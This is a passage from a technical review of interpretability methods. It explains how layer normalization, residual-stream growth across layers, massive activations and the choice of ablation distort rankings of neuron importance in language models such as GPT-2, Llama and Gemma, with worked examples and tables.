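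The main experiment used GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its mean activation and measured the absolute change in the loss, averaged over 25,600 tokens. They did this in two ways:

- For the total effect, LayerNorm recomputed its divisor after the ablation.
- For the direct effect, they kept the divisor at its original value.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

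They summarize the difference as 1 minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. For the entropy neurons, this value was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. These figures aren't strictly shares of the total effect, because both effects are averages of absolute changes, and on a given token the direct effect and the effect through the divisor can have opposite signs.

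The entropy neurons can make a long contribution to the final stream with little direct effect because they write almost exclusively in directions that the matrix producing the logits converts into almost no change in any logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional stream. Writing in them still lengthens the stream, so the final norm divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

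A neuron needs a long output vector to raise the divisor much. A contribution perpendicular to the stream and 10% as long raises it by only 0.5%. If half of the stream's length already lies in the neuron's direction, the same contribution raises the divisor by about 5%. Entropy neurons share only a dozen directions, so their outputs probably often overlap and can strengthen each other's effect on the divisor.

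Dividing all the logits by the same number leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so an entropy neuron changes the model's confidence much more than its top prediction. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and its margin is 4. If an entropy neuron raises the divisor by a third, the margin falls to 3:

| | Margin 4 | Margin 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred token | 0.982 | 0.953 | −0.029 |
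| Loss if the preferred token is correct | 0.018 | 0.049 | +0.030 |
| Loss if the other token is correct | 4.018 | 3.049 | −0.970 |

Stolfo and colleagues observed that neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer slightly increases the loss when the model predicts correctly and greatly reduces it when the model is wrong. They also gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which it can predict with great confidence. Holding the neuron at its earlier mean activation during the copy reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repeated text, the reduction was up to 20%.

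An active entropy neuron ranks high by output norm but low by any score that freezes the norm, including RelP. Direct logit attribution, a common method that freezes the divisor and multiplies each contribution by the logit weights, would also miss most of the neuron's effect. Gradient × activation includes the effect through the divisor if it differentiates the norm, though not always accurately.

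A neuron's score also depends on the quantity used to measure its effect. Accuracy barely changes when only the model's confidence changes. Signed changes in the loss can cancel when averaged, so Stolfo and colleagues use absolute values.

Some neurons regulate confidence without working through the norm. In Pythia 410M, the same researchers found neurons that shift the model's predictions towards or away from how common each token is in text. These neurons act on the logits directly, so freezing the norm would not hide their effect.

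*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, which suggests that these neurons don't explain differences in confidence between the two versions of a model. It looked for them by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors, then keeping the ten with the lowest variance.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Removing layer normalization is a direct way to test how much it distorts the scores. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the varying divisor in one norm at a time with a constant, set to the divisor's average value, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

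| | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text, GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Loss on web text, GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |
| Error of direct logit attribution, GPT-2 Small | 49.07% | 57.85% | 0% |

Removing LayerNorm cost little in performance: the loss was 0.067 higher than the control's in GPT-2 Small and 0.025 higher in GPT-2 XL.

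The last row compares direct logit attribution with the exact effect of subtracting a component's output from the final stream. The error is the average difference between them, as a percentage of the average exact effect. The two calculations are identical when the divisor doesn't vary, so the error must then be 0%. The 49.07% error in the original model is more informative because it shows that freezing the norm can give seriously wrong estimates.

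However, that figure is for whole attention heads, and most neurons probably have much smaller errors. The error depends on how much a component changes the divisor, and the randomly chosen neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested changed it too little to matter. Baroni and colleagues also measured the correct token's logit, not its difference from other logits, so part of the error could be an equal shift in every token's logit, which would not affect the probabilities.

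Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives an object, and compared the estimates with the results of actually patching the residual stream before each layer. Averaged across layers, the improvement over the control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

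This was surprising because researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors in the residual stream. Other nonlinear steps, such as attention, may cause most of those errors. The result doesn't contradict the finding of Ali and colleagues. They compared whole inputs with a blank text, whereas Baroni and colleagues swapped names between otherwise similar prompts, which may change the stream's direction much more than its length.

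The entropy neurons provide the clearest result. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons ranked highest in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm, and they kept their long output vectors and low variance across logits. Setting any of them to its mean activation increased the loss in the original model. The increase was smaller in the control, so fine-tuning itself had weakened the effect somewhat. The effect disappeared in the model without LayerNorm.

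Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered the entropy of its output by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither. A neuron that acts through LayerNorm can therefore lose almost all its importance when LayerNorm is removed, even if its output vector stays long.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

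### The learned gain

The gains γ are another reason output norms can disagree. If a later layer multiplies the normalized stream by a weight matrix W, the result is W(γ ⊙ x/r), which equals (W diag(γ))(x/r). A researcher can therefore fold the gains into W and set them all to 1 without changing the model's behavior. Stolfo and colleagues do this before analyzing the weights.

Folding changes the length of a neuron's contribution after normalization, but not the neuron's output vector or what it adds to the stream. For example, suppose a stream has two coordinates, with gains of 3 and 0.5 and a divisor of 1. Neuron P adds (1, 0) and neuron Q adds (0, 2).

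| Where the length is measured | P | Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the stream | 1 | 2 | Q |
| After the norm, before folding | 3 | 1 | P |
| After the norm, after folding | 1 | 2 | Q |

Neither order is correct for every later layer. A downstream neuron with original weights (1, 1) receives 3 from P and 1 from Q, while one with weights (1, 10) receives 3 from P and 10 from Q. Folding changes these weights to (3, 0.5) and (3, 5) but doesn't change the amounts received. Gradient × activation includes both the gains and the weights, so folding doesn't affect it, whether or not the norm is frozen.

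Each layer normalization in the model also has its own gains, so no single corrected output norm would suit all the layers that receive a neuron's contribution.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input, so scores based on output norm need a further adjustment in LayerNorm models. A neuron with the output vector (5, 5, 5, 5) has an output norm of 10 at an activation of 1, but LayerNorm removes its entire contribution. A neuron with the vector (1, −1, 0, 0) has an output norm of only 1.41, but its mean is zero, so subtracting the mean removes none of it. Stolfo and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of each output vector before measuring its length. This adjustment would be a mistake in an RMSNorm model, because RMSNorm keeps the mean.

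### Models that normalize the MLP's output

In Llama and many other models, the MLP reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output directly. Some models normalize the output too:

new stream = x + Norm(MLP(Norm(x)))

*Peri-LN* (2025) calls this arrangement Peri-LN, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as models that have it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) adds GLM-4 9B but describes OLMo 2 as normalizing only the output. Whichever description of OLMo 2 is right, normalization changes the vector a·w before it reaches the stream in all of these models. *LayerRoPE* places the newer Qwen3.5 with the models that normalize only the input, so the older formula still applies to it.

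Let y be the MLP's raw output and γ′ the gains of the norm that follows it. With RMSNorm, the neuron's contribution to the stream is

a · (γ′ ⊙ w) · √d/‖y‖

If all the gains are 1, the length of this vector is √d times |a| · ‖w‖/‖y‖, the output-norm ratio that Gao and colleagues call CETT. The ratio is therefore better justified in their two Gemma 3 models than in Llama, where it doesn't measure the size of what reaches the stream. It still omits the gains. *LayerRoPE* found that these grow almost steadily with depth in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, so the same ratio corresponds to a longer contribution in a later layer.

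In these models, plain output norms can't be compared between layers because each layer's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying a layer's entire down-projection by 10 makes y ten times longer, but layer normalization then divides by ten times as much. Every output norm in that layer is now ten times larger, while the model's behavior and the corrected contribution stay the same.

Each neuron's contribution also depends on the other neurons in its layer. With gains of 1, the MLP adds a vector of length √d regardless of its neurons' activations. If the MLP in the opening example had such a norm, it would add (0.31, 0.62, 1.87, 0). Without C, it would add (0.89, 1.79, 0, 0), which has the same length. B's contribution nearly triples, although its activation is unchanged.

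The target m rises from 1.52 to 1.70 when C is switched off. Subtracting C's corrected contribution from the stream and leaving the other contributions unchanged would predict a rise to 1.93, more than double the true change. The corrected formula gives what a neuron adds on a given token, but predicting the effect of an ablation also requires the new divisor.

The zero-sum rule now also applies within each MLP. If the MLP has no output bias, multiplying all its neurons' activations on one token by the same positive number leaves the normalized output unchanged. The neurons' gradient × activation scores on that token must therefore sum to zero for any target, provided the norm is differentiated. Researchers can use this to check that an attribution program handles the second norm properly.

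It is easy to record the wrong vector in Gemma 2, which applies a second norm to the outputs of its attention and MLP parts before adding them to the stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checked whether the recorded outputs added up to the actual change in the stream. The median relative error was 0.94 with the raw outputs and 0.00000008 with the outputs of the second norms. The names in the code make this mistake more likely, because "post_attention_layernorm" normalizes the attention output in Gemma 2 but is the norm before the MLP in Llama and Qwen.

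## Residual scale and comparisons across layers and tokens

Even with the right vectors recorded, ranking neurons correctly across the whole model is harder than ranking them within one layer. Neurons in the same layer add to the residual stream at the same point, so on any one token the stream's length affects all their scores equally. Neurons in different layers add to the stream at points where its length differs, and a neuron in an early layer has many more layers after it that can use or undo its contribution.

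### How the stream grows

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, which makes the stream longer unless that vector points against what is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that all attention and MLP outputs in an untrained model have the same expected length, because their inputs are normalized. If these outputs are also roughly perpendicular, n of them with length s add up to a vector of length about s√n. The newest output is then about 1/√n as long as the stream, which is a half for the fourth output and an eighth for the 64th.

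During training, later layers can learn to write longer vectors, although weight decay discourages this. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the residual stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold overall. A contribution of length 5 at layer 41 therefore makes up about the same fraction of the stream as one of length 1 at layer 5. One explanation is that a layer receives only the normalized copy of the stream, which makes it hard to produce a vector of the right length to erase earlier information. It is easier to add a longer vector that reduces that information's share of the stream. In some older open models, the stream instead shrinks over part of its depth.

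Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school math problems. The ratio was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B models behaved similarly. In the Qwen 3 models the ratio fell less in the later layers, and in the 32B model the early layers seemed to matter less than the late ones, so a single fixed correction for depth would not suit every model.

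*LayerRoPE* examined 16 language models from nine families and found that the learned gains of the norm before the MLP tend to grow from layer to layer. Larger gains give later MLPs larger inputs. In a gated MLP, when the gate's inputs are large and positive, doubling the gain roughly quadruples the activations, because the gate and up factors both double. Ranking neurons across the whole model by raw activation may favor late layers for this reason alone.

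Output norms are even less comparable between models. In a Llama-style model, multiplying the embeddings and every layer's output matrices by 10 makes the residual stream and the output norms ten times as large. The normalized copies of the stream stay the same (ignoring ε), so the model still computes the same function. Some new architectures also deliberately change how the stream grows. The design proposed in *LayerRoPE* ended with four times the stream variance of an ordinary model at 1.3 billion parameters, while the one in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes each layer's contribution independent of the stream's current length.

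### Two neurons with equal output norms

Suppose an early neuron and a late neuron each add a vector of length 2 to the residual stream, in the direction that the target measures. The stream has length 20 at the early neuron's layer, 160 at the late neuron's layer and 200 at the end. Just after the early neuron, another component takes the stream's coordinate in that direction, divides it by the stream's length, multiplies it by k, and adds the result in the same direction. The target is the final coordinate in that direction divided by 200. All the divisors are held constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

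If k is 30, the component adds 30 × 2/20 = 3 to the early neuron's contribution of 2, for a total of 5. If k is −15, it subtracts 1.5, leaving 0.5.

| Score | Early neuron | Late neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output norm | 2 | 2 |
| Output norm / stream at the neuron's own layer | 0.100 | 0.0125 |
| Output norm / final stream | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient × activation, k = 30 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Gradient × activation, k = −15 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

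The two neurons tie on plain output norm. The early neuron scores far higher on the ratio to the local stream, because its vector makes up a larger part of what the next layer receives. But it has no advantage in direct effect on the output, because both vectors are still in the stream at the end, where the final norm divides them by the same number. The neurons differ only in what the layers between them do with the early contribution, and gradient × activation is the only one of these scores that reflects this.

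Those layers may well counteract the early neuron's output. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that after the first few layers, the outputs of layers in the first half mostly pointed against the residual stream, which suggests that those layers were partly erasing it. In the second half, the outputs pointed along the stream.

The same researchers also skipped one layer at a time and recorded the largest changes. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers' computations, as its small ratio to the stream would suggest, but it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped layers only at earlier positions, most layers in the second half had little effect on predictions for later tokens. The ratio to the local stream therefore seems to predict a layer's influence on other layers better than its influence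 on the next token. These experiments removed whole layers, so individual neurons could behave differently.

Scores that count only direct effects on the output might favor late layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) considers this possibility because its score for attention heads is highest in the late layers of several models. Activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another, also placed its top ten heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The two methods overlapped much less on individual heads, with only two of the top ten in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

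### Ranking within each layer

A simple way around the problem is to compare neurons only with others in their own layer. Shilov and colleagues keep the top five in each layer, and Shi and colleagues keep the top 3%. Another option is to rescale each layer's scores and then merge them into one list. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, divided each score by the L2 norm of all the scores in its layer:

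rescaled score = score / √(sum of the squared scores in the layer)

They did this because the scale of the raw scores varied with depth. They scored feature maps in image classifiers, where each map is the output of one filter applied at every position in the image. They removed the maps one at a time, measured the absolute change in loss, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from several scores. The table gives the rank correlations for their version of gradient × activation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

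| Network and dataset | Within layers | All layers, raw | All layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Rescaling helped greatly in all five cases. This is somewhat surprising, because gradient × activation estimates a change in loss, which should already have the same units in every layer. Part of the reason may be that the formula averages over the positions in a feature map, whereas the first-order effect of removing the map is the sum over those positions. In VGG-16, maps in the first layer usually have 256 times as many positions as maps in the last convolutional layer, so averaging puts the layers on very different scales. A language model's neurons are all scored on the same tokens, so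 they don't have this problem, and rescaling may help much less.

Rescaling didn't help every score, even in the image networks. For AlexNet on ImageNet, it reduced the correlation for weight size from 0.67 to 0.44.

Some of the same researchers later criticized the method in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019). They say that it assumed all layers were equally important and that it fails in networks with skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. The residual stream is such a connection. Their new score squares the product of each weight and its gradient and needs no rescaling by layer. Its correlation with the measured effects of removal was above 0.93 in large image networks, including some with skip connections.

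Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) had already applied the older rescaling to transformers in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, where they used it on gradient-based scores for attention heads and cited the 2016 recommendation. They pruned about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT without a noticeable loss in performance, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the rescaling.

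More recent work on attention heads makes similar choices. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) standardizes scores within each layer because the residual stream grows with depth, and says that standardizing across the whole model "ranks layers, not heads". *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared a head's output norm on the last token with the norms of other heads in its layer and, separately, with other vectors within the same head. The comparison within the head always did worse. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) offers the option of dividing by either the layer's total or the whole model's total, but only dividing by the layer's total can change the ranking.

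### The cost of treating layers equally

Rescaling by layer can spoil even perfect scores. Suppose the scores in two layers of three neurons are exactly equal to the neurons' ablation effects:

| Neuron | True effect | Rank | Rescaled by layer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 2 |
| X2 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 | 3 |
| X3 | 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Y1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Y2 | 0.01 | 5 (tie) | 0.03 | 5 (tie) |
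| Y3 | 0.01 | 5 (tie) | 0.03 | 5 (tie) |

Layer Y has almost no effect, but rescaling ranks its strongest neuron, Y1, first in the whole model. Keeping only the top neuron in each layer would also select Y1 and would drop X2, whose effect is about 27 times as large as Y1's. Rescaling also favors layers in which one neuron stands out. If n neurons in a layer have equal scores, each gets a rescaled score of only 1/√n.

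Treating layers equally makes sense when the error in scale between them is larger than the real difference in their importance. It is fairly reasonable in VGG-16, where Molchanov and colleagues found that every layer had some important feature maps and some unimportant ones. It would be harder to defend in a study of how Llama 3.1 70B carries information forward to later tokens, because an equal quota for each layer would take about half of the selected neurons from layers that hardly affect those tokens.

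Selecting the same number of neurons from each layer makes more sense when the aim is to cover all the layers. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" are in six different layers, and a single ranking of all neurons could easily have missed some of them. To compare importance across layers, a researcher could ablate a sample of neurons in each layer and use the results to fit one scale factor per layer. With 50 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this would take 1,600 forward passes per prompt, compared with about 459,000 to ablate every neuron individually, and it would preserve real differences between layers.

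Depth can also confound tests of a ranking. If the selected neurons are mostly in one layer and the random controls come from all over the model, any difference between the two groups may be due to the layer. Alam therefore replaces each selected head with a random head from the same layer, and repeats the draw ten times because results for random sets vary widely.

### Why narrow layers can get higher scores

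In some networks, gradient-based scores have the same total in every layer. Take a plain network with ReLU and no biases, in which all information passes through every layer. Multiplying all the weights in any one layer by k multiplies the final output y by k. Let R be the quantity of interest, such as the loss. Differentiating R with respect to k at k = 1 gives

sum over the layer's weights of (weight × ∂R/∂weight) = y · ∂R/∂y

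The right side is the same for every layer. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version of this rule in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. Because every layer has the same total score, the average score in a layer is inversely proportional to its number of weights. If the total is 1, a layer with 1,000 weights averages 0.001 per weight, and one with 10,000 averages 0.0001.

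A global ranking therefore prunes the largest layers first. Tanaka and colleagues show that this can delete an entire layer and make the network untrainable, even when other layers still have weights that could be removed. They avoid this by removing a few weights at a time and recomputing the scores. As a layer shrinks, its fixed total score is spread over fewer weights, so their scores rise.

The rule also applies to neurons, because summing weight × gradient over a neuron's output vector gives its gradient × activation. In a plain network, neurons in narrow layers therefore have higher average scores. But a transformer's residual stream bypasses each MLP, so scaling one MLP's weights doesn't scale the final output, and layers can have different total scores. Most language models also give all their MLPs the same width.

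The number of components per layer matters more when a list mixes neurons with attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads and 14,336 neurons per layer. If the two groups had equal total scores, the average head would score 448 times as high as the average neuron because there are fewer heads. This ratio is less reliable for absolute values, since scores of opposite sign no longer cancel.

### Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats

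In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports that a gradient score systematically overrates early layers. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP in each of its four layers. The score was the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights. Ye compared this score with the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its mean.

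The average rank correlation was 0.72 over nine training runs on reversal and 0.27 over ten runs on sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero gave similar averages, 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting.

Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if its gradient-based rank is at least six places too high, and a "Hidden Hero" if that rank is at least six places too low. The table shows the number of attention heads of each kind over all ten sorting runs.

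| Layer | Average gradient size | Overrated heads | Underrated heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
| Third | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| Fourth | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

The gradients were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the fourth, so a head's layer largely determined its score. Ranking heads within each layer would have removed this bias.

Ye also argues that the overrated components back each other up. Removing one lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, about 14 times as much. Some of that difference is simple addition, because the joint removal covers a whole group. The sorting runs averaged 3.5 overrated heads each. If the groups were about that size, the separate effects would sum to around 11 points, and the joint effect would be about four times that. Joint drops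 also ranged widely between runs, from 10 to 73 points. One run shows no sign of backup, since its joint drop was only 14 points while single removals averaged 9.

The label "overrated" also depends on ablating components one at a time. When Ye removed the two most overrated components together on sorting, performance fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated. On reversal, the drops were 10.1 and 36.4 points, respectively. The gradient's high scores for the early heads in the sorting models may therefore have been partly correct for those heads as a group.

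The experiment scores whole heads and MLPs in toy models, rather than testing gradient × activation for neurons. It uses the size of weight gradients without multiplying by the weights or activations, so the score depends on the neurons' arbitrary scales. The result is a good reason to check any gradient ranking for a bias towards early layers, but researchers can't use it to estimate how large that bias would be in Llama.

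### Tokens with enormous norms

The stream's length also varies between tokens, sometimes hugely. In many models, a few coordinates of the stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual on a few tokens. Researchers call these values massive activations, although they are coordinates of the stream rather than activations of neurons. They occur most often on the first token and help create attention sinks, which are tokens that add little but receive most of a head's attention when it has nothing useful to attend to. The head must put its attention somewhere because its weights must sum to one.

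A single token with an unusually large residual stream vector can dominate an average. For example, in a text of 128 tokens, the residual stream might have length 3,000 on the first token and 100 on the others. Neuron S adds a vector of length 300 on the first token and nothing on the others. Neuron T adds a vector of length 2 on every token.

| Way of averaging | S | T | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
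| Mean output norm | 2.34 | 2.00 | S |
| Root-mean-square output norm | 26.5 | 2.00 | S |
| Mean output norm without the first token | 0 | 2.00 | T |
| Mean ratio to the stream | 0.0008 | 0.0198 | T |

Measuring a neuron's output relative to the residual stream reduces the influence of the first token. But neuron S may still be important. If it helps create the attention sink, switching it off could affect every later token that relies on the sink. Leaving out the first token would hide such a neuron, but including it could fill the top of the list with neurons that do nothing on ordinary text.

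Gradient × activation can also badly underestimate a neuron's effect here. Suppose one neuron supplies a vector of length 2,998 on the first token, and everything else in the stream is perpendicular to it and has length 100. The neuron's vector points almost exactly along the stream, so the derivative of the norm cancels nearly all of it. If we scale the stream to length 1, the first-order estimate is that removing the neuron would move it by about 0.03. It would actually move by about 1.4, because only the perpendicular remainder is left, and that is nearly at right angles to the original stream.

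An unusually long residual vector on the first token can also change conclusions about a whole model. In Gemma-3-12B, the residual stream on the first token is 11 times its usual length at one layer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that this was the only model in its set above a reference value on its measure of depth, exceeding it by 17%. Rescaling the tokens' residual vectors to equal length, with no other change, put the model below the reference.

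### Massive activations and learned features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how massive activations can distort the top of an importance ranking of the features that sparse autoencoders learn. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They trained several autoencoders on the middle layer of each of ten language models, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero.

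They then checked whether the top 50 features recurred in other runs, counting a feature as shared if another run had a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. In five of the models, the features that seemed most important were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. An average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

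Delisle and Tan trace this to a single direction, the first principal component, along which the activations vary most. Because of massive activations, this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An autoencoder can rebuild it from many sets of features that partly cancel each other, and each run ends up with a different set. Ablating one of these features breaks the cancellation, which damages the output and gives the feature a high score.

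Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Excluding features aligned with the direction from the ranking, without retraining, gave a share of 77.5–96%. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the direction was less dominant, the original shares were already 87% and 92%.

These percentages don't apply to neurons. The sharing rate measures whether separately trained autoencoders find the same directions in one fixed model, but a fixed model always has the same neurons. Neurons could still cancel each other in the dominant direction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

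The results on which tokens to exclude are more directly useful for ranking neurons. Excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations. A cutoff based on the length of the residual vector also excludes those tokens. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on a published set of Qwen autoencoders. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens' activations in the layers they tested, but almost eliminated the distortion in the measured reconstruction error.

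## What ablation measures, and how reliably

A ranking score is only as good as its agreement with ablation, but the effect of ablating a neuron depends on what replaces its activation and which outcome the researcher measures. A single neuron's effect can also be smaller than the measurement error, and later parts of the model can hide it by compensating.

### The replacement value

The table lists the common choices. Each has a matching first-order score, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient.

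| Ablation | Replacement value | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | a · ∂m/∂a |
| Mean | The neuron's average activation, μ | (a − μ) · ∂m/∂a |
| Resample | Its activation a′ on a random other input | (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a |
| Counterfactual | Its activation a₀ on a similar prompt without the relevant information | (a − a₀) · ∂m/∂a |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | (a − a*) · ∂m/∂a |

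The usual gradient × activation therefore estimates zero ablation. The output-norm score also matches zero ablation, because |a| · ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that zeroing removes. For mean ablation, the equivalent score is |a − μ| · ‖w‖. Frozen-norm scores correspond to an ablation that also holds the normalization divisors at their original values.

Zero and mean ablation can give completely different results for a neuron with a high, nearly constant activation. Suppose the target rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation in either of two neurons. The last three columns show the average absolute change in the target.

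| Neuron | Activation | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9.9 or 10.1, equally often | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Switching | 0 or 4, equally often | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Steady looks important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation, and both results are correct. The model relies on the vector of about 10w that Steady always adds, but the neuron's activation carries almost no information about the text, so a fixed bias could supply the same vector. Zero ablation suits researchers who plan to delete neurons outright, while mean ablation suits those who want to know which neurons distinguish one input from another.

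More generally, if the target is linear in the activation with slope k, the average squared effect is k²(μ² + σ²) for zero ablation, k²σ² for mean ablation, and 2k²σ² for resample ablation, where μ and σ are the activation's mean and standard deviation. Only the zero-ablation effect depends on μ. The resample-ablation effect is twice the mean-ablation effect because both the original activation and its replacement vary.

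The choice between zero and mean ablation matters little in models whose mean activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate units selected for grammatical tasks and compared the drops in performance. The correlation was 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the means were tiny. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero. For circuits made of MLP neurons, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 between the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation. But in two Llama-3.2-3B models, its index of how necessary the RelP circuits were was 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation and 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation.

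### Deleting information and inserting false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. The replacement deletes the information the activation carried, and it can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, a classifier might rely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The damage measured by KL divergence is then infinite, although the component supplied only one bit of information.

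Optimal ablation aims to minimize spoofing. It replaces an activation with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones, and it finds that constant by gradient descent. Because the constant is the same for every input, it carries no information about the text. If the target were linear in the activation and the damage were measured by squared error, the best constant would be the mean.

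Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal damage as a share of this, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
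| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's definition, spoofing accounts for almost nine-tenths of the median component's effect under zero ablation. The low damage under optimal ablation is expected, since they fitted the constants to achieve it. The last row matters more for rankings because it shows that zero ablation orders the components quite differently from the other methods. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable but imperfect basis for comparison, since the similar prompt still carries information about the original. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a fitted constant could make the model use mechanisms it does not normally use for the task.

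These results are for attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For a single neuron, the search covers only one number, but a researcher would have to repeat it for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 459,000 neurons.

### The outcome

Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second token is the correct one. Ablating neuron X, Y or Z changes the probabilities as follows:

| Neuron ablated | New probabilities | Log probability of the original top token | KL divergence | Loss on the correct token | Top prediction |
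|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.023 | −0.29 | Still wrong |
| Y | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0 | 0.220 | +1.10 | Still wrong |
| Z | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.058 | −0.43 | Now right |

Neuron Y has the largest effect on KL divergence and loss but no effect on the log probability of the top token. Neuron Z is the only one that affects accuracy, which improves when Z is removed.

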